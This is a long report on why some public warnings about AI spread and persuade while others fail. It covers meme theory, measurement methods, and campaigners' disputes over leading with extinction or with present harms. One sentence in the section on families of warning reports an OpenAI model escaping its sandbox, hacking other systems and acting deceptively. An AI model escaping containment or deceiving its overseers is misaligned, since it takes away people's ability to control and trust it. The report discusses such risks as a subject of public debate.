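# Which warnings about AI spread among the public, and which fail

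## How a warning spreads and what counts as success

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from researchers, campaign groups, politicians and some of the companies that build it. The extinction message is the warning that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. Other warnings concern present harms, meaning damage that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. People who share the same fears often disagree about which warnings to put before the public, partly because they disagree about what it means for a warning to work. A video might draw ten million views without changing opinion, while a careful briefing might persuade nearly everyone who sits through it but reach very few people.

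This report distinguishes four outcomes of a warning. Reach is how many people come across the message. Retention is what they remember of it after a delay. Persuasion is a change in belief or policy preference that the message causes. Action is what people do about it, such as phoning a legislator, joining a group or changing their vote.

Campaigners often explain the spread of a warning by its "memetic fitness", which means how readily people notice, remember and pass on an idea, whether or not it is true. The phrase comes from an analogy with genes that most specialists are now suspicious of.

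### Memes, and the objection that minds do not copy

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme", shortened from a Greek root for imitation, for a unit of cultural transmission analogous to the gene. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He argued that memes spread from brain to brain by imitation, and that their success depends on longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many more copies it produces) and copying-fidelity (how exact those copies are). Memes also compete, in a loose sense, because a brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, and newspaper space and broadcasting time are limited.

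That list does not include truth. Dawkins attributed the persistence of belief in God to its psychological appeal, and the same reasoning applies to true ideas. An accurate warning about AI still has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen.

Writers on AI safety have adopted roughly this idea. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* discusses why ideologies that welcome the replacement of humanity by AI might spread, leaving aside whether they are right. The essay suggests that they offer relief to people who build AI while knowing the arguments for its dangers, because a story that makes the outcome heroic or inevitable removes the contradiction. Human extinction is also painful to think about, so ideas that play down the risk have an advantage unrelated to evidence. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay supports it with psychological theory and examples rather than measurements.

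Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" when he extended the analogy to copying-fidelity, because scientists change an idea nearly every time they pass it on, and he had done the same with other people's ideas in that book. He therefore defined an idea-meme as the core that everyone who understands the idea has in common. Where some people accept one component and reject another, he counted two memes. By that rule, "AI is dangerous" and "a system trained to pursue a goal may resist shutdown" are separate memes, and the first can spread without the second.

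The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005) that people reconstruct ideas when they communicate, rather than copying them like a "xerox machine". Words give the listener evidence of what a speaker means. The listener combines that evidence with background knowledge and the situation to form their own thought, and keeps whatever is useful in it. Similarly, a person who watches someone cook a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce every gesture and flaw. On this view, because people aren't trying to copy what they hear, the changes they make in retelling it are not copying errors.

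Some stories stay recognisable for centuries even though people change them in retelling. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024) argues that these changes tend to pull different versions towards the same few points, called attractors, such as the standard form of a folktale. Suppose a speaker says that a company might lose control of a system whose goals differ from those of its makers. A listener brought up on films about killer robots may remember this as a warning about a machine that hates people. Ten such listeners may each arrive at that version independently, and an observer who compared their accounts would think the message had been passed on faithfully, although nobody had said it. *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (Sperber, 2000) had already made the general point that very similar items can be causally linked without one inheriting its content from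 another.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Cultural Evolution* (2007, revised 2023) reviews further objections. Unlike a gene copy, which has one parent, a person's belief may come from a dozen neighbours. Ideas are also connected, so it is hard to say where one meme stops and the next begins. In response, some defenders of the concept, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, accept reliable resemblance in place of strict copying, and some grant that only part of culture consists of memes. Memetics never became an established science. Most researchers in the wider field of cultural evolution study how the frequency of ideas changes in a population without assuming gene-like units. Claidière and Sperber describe the live dispute as being about the relative weight of selection (people adopting some versions and not others) and attraction.

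How much Sperber's objection matters for a warning about AI depends on how the warning spreads. Clicking "share" reproduces a video almost perfectly, so *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (Acerbi, 2016) suggests that "meme" may suit online content better than oral culture. Online content can still change as people copy it. When Facebook posts asked readers to copy and paste the text instead of sharing it, about 11% of the copies differed from the original. A viewer who tells a colleague about a video has to reconstruct the whole message. Sperber's objection therefore matters little for counting shares but a great deal for fidelity, which is how much of a message's original meaning survives retelling. "Memetic fitness" is still a usable shorthand for how easily an idea spreads, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the idea arrives unchanged.

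### The steps between exposure and action

*What makes a meme successful?*, by the Belgian cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen, divides the spread of an idea into four stages. A person must assimilate the idea, retain it, and express it in a form others can perceive, and the expression must then reach someone else. For public warnings, this section regroups these stages and adds a last one. People must notice the message, understand and remember it, pass it on, and finally act on it.

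People are more likely to notice a warning if it is new or stands out from its surroundings. Understanding it is harder, because a new idea has to connect with something the listener already knows, and most people know very little that connects with a warning about "misaligned objectives". Remembering it is harder still. Heylighen gives the example of a news item reporting the exact result of an election in Swaziland, which listeners can easily understand but will forget within a week unless they live there. People remember information longer when it is repeated or matters to them personally.

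A person may then keep an idea for years without mentioning it, perhaps because they think it would bore others, don't know how to put it, or want to keep it secret. For example, someone might take the extinction message seriously but stay quiet about it because of how it would sound at dinner.

Heylighen also noticed a trade-off that people who explain AI risk will recognize. Precise language helps preserve the original idea. Informal language is simpler and so easier to absorb, but the listener may absorb a different idea from the one the speaker had.

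His scheme fits warnings badly in one respect. He places acceptance inside the first stage and assumes that people usually do not memorise claims they do not believe. Yet people remember and repeat claims in order to laugh at them, so a warning can spread widely among those who reject it. Persuasion should therefore be measured separately from reach.

A message can therefore succeed at some steps and fail at others, in almost any combination. A clip of a robot apocalypse might get attention, be remembered and spread widely without changing anyone's vote. A technical memo with three hundred readers might lead one of them to redraft a bill. A parent who hears that a particular chatbot is unsafe for children might delete it without telling anyone else.

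### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are made up. Suppose that each person who shares a warning exposes 200 others to it. Of those, 20% notice it, half of those who notice keep it in mind, and 5% of those who keep it go on to share it:

200 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1

If each person who shares a warning reaches 200 others, of whom forty notice it, twenty keep the message and one shares it, then 100 sharers lead to another 100 in each round. If a new opening line raises the proportion who notice from 20% to 30% and the other rates stay the same, each sharer leads to an average of 1.5 new ones. After five rounds, the number of sharers is 100 × 1.5⁵, or about 759, compared with 100 for the original message.

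Heylighen wrote the same relation as a formula, F = A × R × E × T. F is the fitness of the meme, which spreads if F is above 1 and dwindles if F is below 1. A is the proportion of encounters that lead to assimilation, and R is the proportion of assimilated memes that people retain, so neither can exceed 1. E is how many times a person who retains the meme expresses it, and T is how many people each expression reaches. In the example, A is 0.2, R is 0.5, E is 0.05 and T is 200.

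Because the terms are multiplied, a 50% increase in any one of them has the same effect on spread, whether more people notice the message or more of those who remember it pass it on. If any term is zero, the message doesn't spread. Heylighen conceded that nobody had a method for deriving the terms' real values from the qualities of a message. The formula is useful for reasoning about where a message fails, but it can't predict how far one will spread.

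The smooth growth in the example is also unlike what happens online. Acerbi reviews a study of Twitter links by Bakshy and colleagues in which a few links produced very large cascades and most were never reposted. An average of one new sharer per sharer can come from a thousand messages that nobody reposts and one that spreads very widely. Audiences also overlap, so the 200 people exposed in the fifth round may include many who saw the message in the first. And a warning with a product below 1 can still reach millions if a broadcaster or a platform shows it to them directly. Heylighen thought that mass media had made this last stage the one where successful and unsuccessful memes differ most.

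The number of people who act also depends on the probability that someone who keeps a message will act on it. Suppose the plainer message in the example includes a clear request, so 10% of the people who keep it contact a representative, while the catchier one is entertaining but only 1% of the people who keep it do the same. The totals below cover five rounds starting from 100 sharers and assume that every exposure reaches a new person.

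| Invented figures | Plainer message | Catchier message |
|---|---|---|
| New sharers per sharer | 1 | 1.5 |
| People exposed | 100,000 | 263,750 |
| People who keep the message | 10,000 | about 39,560 |
| Proportion of these who act | 10% | 1% |
| People who act | 1,000 | about 396 |

The catchier message has more than two and a half times the reach of the other but yields fewer than half as many calls. Growth compounds, so if nothing slowed the catchier message, it would overtake the other in total calls in the ninth round. By then, about 1.5 million different people would need to have seen it. The Twitter evidence suggests that very few real warnings keep growing for that long.

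### The families of AI warning

Warnings about AI fall into seven main families. The first is extinction and loss of control, in which AI systems escape correction. The second is misuse, in which people use AI for fraud, surveillance or weapons. The third is about jobs, and covers layoffs and the disappearance of careers. The fourth is about children and relationships, and covers chatbots that harm young users or stand in for human company. The fifth is inequality, the fear that the gains will go to a few owners. The sixth is about the electricity use, water use and pollution of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. The seventh is about reckless companies, which are accused of racing each other and cutting corners on safety.

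The families overlap, and researchers divide them in different ways. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion-research firm Engagious, sorts them by time. It lists jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy as current problems, and human-caused catastrophe among the future ones. In between are "emerging" problems, such as an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. That episode belongs to three families: loss of control, reckless companies and the news.

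Any ranking of warnings also depends on which ones the researchers list, since a concern left off the list cannot be ranked. In October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking studied 16 common concerns about AI with 403 participants. The list included the concern that AI systems might suffer, which fits none of the seven families. It had no item on data centres or on children's access to inappropriate content, though the group noted that both had become more prominent while the study was running.

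People who describe AI's risks in their own words also don't keep to the campaigners' categories. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why. The most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Part of that answer fits under relationships, but the rest doesn't clearly fit any category.

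### What comes to mind and what ranks high

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one experiment, they asked people whether certain consonants, including K, occur more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K is more common as the third letter. The shortcut often works because common things tend to be easy to recall. It misleads when examples are easy to recall for another reason, such as a film, a recent headline or a striking image.

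People who judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, rather than by the strength of the evidence, can overestimate or underestimate the dangers that AI warnings describe. Someone who has recently read about a chatbot and a teenager's death may overestimate how often such deaths occur. Human extinction has never happened, so the same person has no examples to recall and may consider it almost impossible, or may judge the risk by how plausible a film about it seemed.

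Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think matter most. (Heylighen uses "salient" in a separate sense, for anything that catches the eye.) Pew found that 57% of Americans, when asked, rate the risks of AI to society as high or very high. That figure does not show whether they would have raised the subject themselves, or whether they would rank AI above rent, crime or their parents' health. A person can have a sincere and settled worry about AI that never affects how they vote, because other issues matter more to them.

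### What each kind of evidence measures

Researchers and campaigners judge warnings by at least seven kinds of evidence. Each relates to a different stage between encountering a warning and acting on it.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Views | How many times a platform showed or played something | Whether anyone was paying attention, believed it or remembered it |
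| Search counts | How many people were curious enough to look a subject up | Why they looked, which may be fear, mockery or homework |
| Polls | What a sample of people say when somebody asks them | Salience, unless respondents name or rank problems themselves, and usually the cause of any change |
| Before-and-after surveys | How far opinion moves when people see a message, best judged against a group that did not see it | Whether the shift lasts, and whether anyone would have chosen to watch |
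| MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) | The order of a set of messages, from people's repeated choices of the strongest and weakest in small groups | Whether even the winner is any good, since every choice is relative |
| Dial tests | Moment-by-moment reactions, as people in a focus group turn a dial while they hear a script | Reactions outside the room, and anything that happens after the session |
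| Transmission chains | What changes and what survives as each person retells a message to the next | Most of ordinary life, where people hear a thing several times from several sources |

Transmission chains are the only method of the seven that tracks fidelity directly. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*. One participant reads a text and writes it out from memory, the next reads that version and does the same, and so on. If the same kind of detail survives across many chains, the researchers infer a content bias, a tendency to remember or pass on one kind of information more than another because of what it says. The chains are simpler than real life, where people don't just pass information along a single line of strangers, but Derex and colleagues defend this simplicity as deliberate because it isolates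 one influence at a time. Newer versions of the method also separate choosing what to read, recalling it, and deciding whether to pass it on. That separation matters for online warnings because people can share them without remembering what they say.

The choice of method can determine which warning looks best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which existential risk was the lowest-performing theme. Researchers in such a test put the messages in front of people, so the results don't reflect a warning's ability to make people stop scrolling. View counts have the opposite fault, because they measure only that ability.

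None of the seven records action. Measuring action requires counting letters, donations, turnout at meetings or votes, and then showing that a particular message caused them. Counting letters is fairly easy, but tracing them to a message is hard because a person who writes to a legislator in September may have seen thirty warnings since the spring and could not say which one prompted the letter.

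## Two views among campaigners: name extinction, or begin with present harms

Most of the campaigners in this section think that advanced AI could kill everyone and want governments to restrict it before it can, but they disagree about what to tell the public. One camp would say outright that AI could cause human extinction. The other would begin with present harms and use the resulting anger to win laws that also guard against catastrophe.

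### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. The goal of its communications strategy is to persuade the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide (MIRI, 2024). MIRI argues for blunt speech because lawmakers trade concessions, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive will probably lose its strongest provisions, as most bills do. It expects lawmakers to hold out for strict laws only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children.

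Several people advised MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of positions that mainstream politicians can take without seeming extreme. MIRI refused, mainly because it is asking for a whole industry to be stopped, which it thinks nobody would do over a mild concern. It also argued that plenty of other groups already do the careful coalition work, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public. It thinks audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions. MIRI accepts that some people will dismiss it or stop inviting it, but hopes that a reputation for speaking plainly will be worth more in the end.

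Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) that the manner of speaking matters too. Listeners pick up on shame, he said, so a speaker who mentions extinction apologetically teaches them to find the idea embarrassing. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might wipe everyone out, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

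Soares's main example of a softened warning is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares pointed instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who said AI regulation would help China or the established companies. He took this as a sign that they had never understood the bill's purpose. He also thought the modest request made the fear behind it look insincere, because people who expect everyone to die usually ask for more than annual reports. Soares conceded that the episode was consistent with both his view and his friend's.

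His newer evidence came from the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states the extinction message. Before publication they approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Soares admits that this evidence is filtered. It shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but not that the public will accept one.

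A small survey gives a better idea of how listeners react. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

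That result doesn't fit the expectation that newcomers will recoil from the extinction message. But the people in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and they were already far more worried than most people when they arrived. They answered just after the event, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The survey therefore doesn't show how someone who would never attend such a talk would respond.

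### Private worry and the 22-word statement

Another reason plain speakers want the warning made in public is that private agreement may change nothing. Suppose that ten legislators each fear extinction from AI, but each would say so publicly only if they expected at least two colleagues to do the same. If they all assume that the others are unconcerned, nobody speaks. Persuasive private briefings would frighten them more without getting any of them to speak, but if three put their names on a public list, the other seven would be willing to speak too. Campaigners say that what these legislators lack is common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that others know it. Soares reported a similar silence in Congress, where members praised his book privately but none would yet endorse it.

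The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declares in one 22-word sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble says that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts share these concerns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, were among the hundreds who signed, as were the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

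The sentence, a model of a short extinction message, contains no account of how AI would kill people, no probability, no date and no policy. People who disagreed about all of these could sign it, including executives who were building the systems. Journalists could also reprint it whole, as the German broadcaster DW did in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), so readers saw the original wording instead of a reporter's version. But the sentence is so short that a reader who agrees with all of it still has no idea what to do next.

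Its organisers treated extinction as a concern to address alongside others. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to confront the risk to human existence while they deal with malicious use and misinformation.

### ControlAI's campaign and its numbers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, thinks the 2023 statement was valuable but far from enough. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and that most had never heard of the statement or had anyone explain the risk to them. In the group's view, a single signature doesn't impress politicians, who would expect people who fear the end of humanity to talk about it constantly, and experts have mostly failed to do so. It cites the time a US senator asked Sam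 Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether Altman had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman did not correct him and talked about employment.

Miotti and colleagues therefore think the problem is a lack of awareness. They think that once people are told that something powerful is being built which nobody understands or can control, most find it intuitive that this is extremely dangerous. Gabriel Alfour had reached the same conclusion in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. He recalled experts warning ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction, and recommending "current issues" instead.

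The campaign's results partly support his side. More than 110 British lawmakers have backed its statement, about half of those it briefed. But the statement is milder than the campaign's aim. It cites the experts' warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised, but it doesn't call for a ban. Many politicians are willing to put their names beside the word "extinction", which the experts had doubted, but they may not be willing to accept the losses that would come from stopping the technology.

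PauseAI, a protest movement that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, also warns openly of extinction. Its *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers that listeners' first instinct will be to dismiss such an extreme scenario as crazy, and advises volunteers to cite leading scientists, avoid jargon and let their own fear and anger show. Yet the first key message in a separate PauseAI guide, *Core messaging and talking points*, is that powerful AI already exists and is changing society.

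### The case for beginning with present harms

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, with Jai Bhambra of the agency Blue State and Rowan Emslie of the Centre for Future Generations, set out the opposing view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI might cause human extinction. But they argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves, and that in the United States the technology lobby would probably win. They think campaigners therefore need part of the public to demand action, and that the extinction message can't produce that demand. By November 2025 the message had been prominent for three years without a mass movement forming behind it.

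They offer three psychological reasons. One, discussed in a later section, is that people avoid reminders of death. Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years and six doublings, the system can handle 64-hour tasks. Someone who sees the first increase of one hour and expects the same increase every four months will predict seven hours. Experiments have found the bias even in highly educated people who know about it. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the bias is why scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, can win media attention and still feel unrealistic.

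The bias is a good reason to expect people to doubt a short timeline, but a weaker reason to expect them to reject the extinction message itself. People don't need to picture a growth curve to believe that a powerful machine might escape control, or to agree with the 22-word statement.

The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Nobody has seen a swarm of nanomachines take people apart, and the nearest reference points are films like *The Terminator*, which make the subject seem like fiction. People can more easily relate to the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. In August 2025 the press reported his death and his family's lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Any parent can imagine such a loss, and many adults can remember being lonely teenagers. The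 paper cites a surge in online searches after the story as a sign of its force.

Strictly speaking, the self-reference effect is about memory. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* extends it to whether people engage with a warning and accept it. But someone may remember every detail of the Raine case and still think the answer is better parenting. More broadly, the paper acknowledges that its use of the psychology is "inferential", since the research comes from other fields, and that its authors know of no direct experiments showing these mechanisms at work in warnings about AI.

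### AI as one grievance among many

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic attachment to an AI. In focus groups, people who talked about work often mentioned respect and being replaceable as well as wages.

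Men and richer respondents were more optimistic about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to other research showing that wealthier people trust institutions more and poorer people feel more aggrieved. They infer that much of the public sees AI as part of a system that is making life harder and less secure, along with high prices, distant employers and distrusted social media companies. If they are right, campaigners need only show people how AI contributes to troubles they already have, not persuade them to care about a new problem. The inference is reasonable, but it combines two correlations, and richer people might also like AI because they use it more or because their own jobs seem safe.

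The researchers then looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents had placed themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements about AI and the world. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into fewer, separate scores. They then fitted a statistical model that treats the population as overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each one. They chose twenty clusters using a rule that rewards accuracy and penalises extra clusters. From these they picked out five groups whose members were readier for civic action and either more concerned about AI or in jobs more exposed to it. The paper concentrates on two of these groups.

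One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, includes an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. Most are educated white-collar workers, often in technical roles. They are keen users of AI and join protests more than most people. They are also twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The other group, the World Guardians, includes about 31.2 million people. They are older, richer and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

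Both groups are promising audiences for almost any political campaign, because the researchers chose them partly for their readiness to act. The segmentation does not show that a message about jobs or children would motivate them more than one about extinction. There is some reason to doubt that it would for the World Guardians, whose leading worries about AI include its use in warfare (57%) and in politics (54%). Those worries are closer to catastrophic risks than to worries about pay.

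Warnings about jobs have a further weakness. People in the study's own focus groups cared a great deal about employment but seldom thought of it as a political issue. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

### From one scandal to general rules

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and teenagers could help protect people from a system that escapes human control. In their account, a scandal draws attention to one harm, and other groups press their own complaints about work, privacy or misinformation. Politicians who face all these complaints at once have a reason to act against the industry's wishes. The laws they pass might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, protect whistleblowers and pay for the damage they cause. None of these rules is specific to children. A regulator set up to examine chatbots would have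 staff, legal powers and access to the companies, and could later turn to more dangerous systems.

Their precedent is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually formed one lasting political agenda. They present it as a guide to thinking rather than a prediction, and describe how the sequence could fail. Lawmakers might settle for age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without creating wider powers. The industry might also portray the campaign as a moral panic.

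Even if campaigning on present harms produces a regulator, that regulator would need new tests to address extinction risk, though it could use the same office and powers. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns nothing about whether a more advanced system would resist being switched off. Somebody would still have to persuade the regulator that this second problem is real, which means taking the extinction message to at least a few officials.

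### What each side says to the other

ControlAI tried something like the present-harms approach before deciding to work only on extinction. Between late 2023 and mid-2024 it ran three campaigns, one of them against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). It now counts any staff time spent promoting concern about job loss or autonomous weapons as a failure. Miotti and colleagues argue that a vague dislike of AI is not enough and is sometimes harmful, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and a public that felt only general unease would accept a half-measure. Campaigners who favor beginning with present harms see environmentalism as a coalition that lasted, but Miotti and colleagues think it lost its purpose. In their view, its supporters had so many different motives that the movement ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped with climate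 change.

A PauseAI organiser writing in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* estimates that about half of the people who join the group care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The organiser says the group still works to keep its message to politicians and journalists on extinction.

Soares's charge of insincerity applies to only some of the campaigners who begin with present harms. It fits those whose real worry is extinction but who talk in public about homework. Parents and trade unionists who worry about chatbots or redundancies are being sincere when they say so, and a campaigner who fears both kinds of harm can honestly begin with either. SB 1047 is also poor evidence on this point, because its drafters had softened a warning about catastrophe rather than starting from a different harm.

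In reply, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in AI safety are misled by their own experience. An early warning of mortal danger moved them to act, so they assume it will move everyone else. But they may be unusual in being able to think about such a danger and remain effective. If so, repeating the message more widely will mostly reach people who can't take it in. Trippenbach and colleagues offer this as a question for research and have no data on it.

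They also address an obvious counterexample. Their own list of films that mobilised the public includes *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, although its subject was as deadly as any AI scenario and no full nuclear war had taken place. They answer that viewers could connect the film with real experience. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren knew the photographs, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of the Second World War.

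That explains part of the difference, but it also lends some support to the other side. American viewers under 38 had been born after the war ended, and few older ones had been in a bombed city. Most had only second-hand knowledge from pictures, lessons and relatives' stories. If that was enough, extinction from AI may be hard to convey because there is no well-known real event to connect it to, and a serious accident could provide one.

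### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on why the public has not mobilised. ControlAI thinks most people have never heard the extinction message from someone who plainly meant it, while the present-harms camp thinks they have heard it and shut it out. Repeating the message would help if ControlAI is right, but not if the present-harms camp is. The evidence above for the first view comes from lawmakers in private briefings and people at a book talk, and the evidence for the second is an absence of protest. Neither side has yet tracked what ordinary people do after hearing the message.

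The two views also make opposite predictions about people who become angry about chatbots or layoffs. Such people might grow more receptive to warnings about extinction, or they might be satisfied once a company adds parental controls. Likewise, a legislature might respond to a narrow scandal with general rules on testing and liability, or with a fix for that problem alone.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the need to make AI a prominent public issue. An organiser in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but could not act without public support. Miotti and colleagues estimate, mostly from gut feeling by their own account, that they would have about a 10% chance of winning a ban with a budget of $50 million a year. One hurdle they considered is making the issue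 one of the ten most salient in the United States and in two or three other major countries. In June 2025, Seismic's respondents placed AI well below that level, and the two camps disagree about whether fear of extinction could ever raise it that high.

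## Two doubts about mass campaigns: lost accuracy and misplaced attention

The campaigners described so far disagree about which danger to put first, but they all want to alarm a large public. Other supporters of AI regulation doubt that spreading the extinction message widely would help. Some of them take the risk of catastrophe seriously but fear that a mass audience will pick up a garbled version of the argument that discredits the careful one. Others think the extinction story is speculative, suits AI companies, and draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

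### How ideas shrink as audiences grow

The worry about accuracy has a history in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Its early promoters sought press coverage for "earning to give", the idea that some people should take a well-paid job and donate much of their salary. The full argument, to which one philosopher devoted 15 journal pages, considered whether somebody else would have done the job anyway and what each person was best suited to. In the headlines, it was reduced to advice that young people should join Wall Street and save the world.

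Vaughan (2017) wrote *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. The model judges any channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much detail it allows, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker can notice and correct a misunderstanding. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails them all.

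Vaughan also argued that a bad introduction to an idea can do lasting harm. A crude article may quickly win a few converts, but it also reaches people who would have liked the idea if they had understood it, and may put them off for good. The Centre therefore turned from the mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. Vaughan cited the headlines and some criticism of the articles as evidence, but had no count of the readers permanently put off.

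Raymond Arnold's essay *You have about Five Words* (also known as "You Get About Five Words") gives rough estimates of how much detail is lost as an audience grows. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day can exchange about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read the same few books, or about 200,000 words. A hundred people will have read several of the same blog posts, and a thousand will have read one. Beyond that, Arnold wrote, "you have about five words." Most people in a large group won't read much of what anyone sends them, and they can't ask the author what it means.

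Arnold said that he had made up the numbers or taken them from sketchy sources. *You get about how many words exactly* repeats the complaint that he never showed why the limit should be five, or why it should apply to thousands of people rather than hundreds or millions. Other readers pointed out that religious communities recite and study very long texts together. Arnold replied that these communities work hard to get everyone reading the same thing, and that his rule describes what happens without that effort. A campaign that pays for one video is much closer to the situation his rule describes than to a religious community.

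He wanted people to plan for the shrinkage, rather than stay silent, by choosing ideas that remain roughly right when most of the words are lost. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does fairly well by that standard. Someone who knows only the six-word title knows the book's central claim and its condition, but not how the deaths would happen, when, or how sure anyone can be.

Other warnings lose more accuracy as they spread. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that the engineers who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* described this as a warning that AI could kill everyone by then. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a headline addressed to a worried television presenter, denied that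 AI was "going to kill all humans by 2030". A claim about what engineers believe had become a claim about what AI could do, and then one about what it would do. Coxon appears to share the engineers' belief, so NDTV's description was fair to him. But a survey could confirm only the first of these claims, by asking engineers what they believe.

### The case against building a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht applied the worry about accuracy to AI campaigns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He argued that complicated arguments about loss of control can't hold a popular movement together, so its organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Covering all of these grievances would require very simple claims. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise found little cohesion among striking Hollywood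 writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

Leicht thinks such a movement would find it hard to correct itself. Its members would judge success by whether they won particular demands, and would see changing those demands as betrayal. But experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies are useful. If a movement had formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, its demand would be unworkable today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they shared a measure of progress, the number of road deaths. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way, so Leicht expects members to hold on to outdated demands or drift towards other causes.

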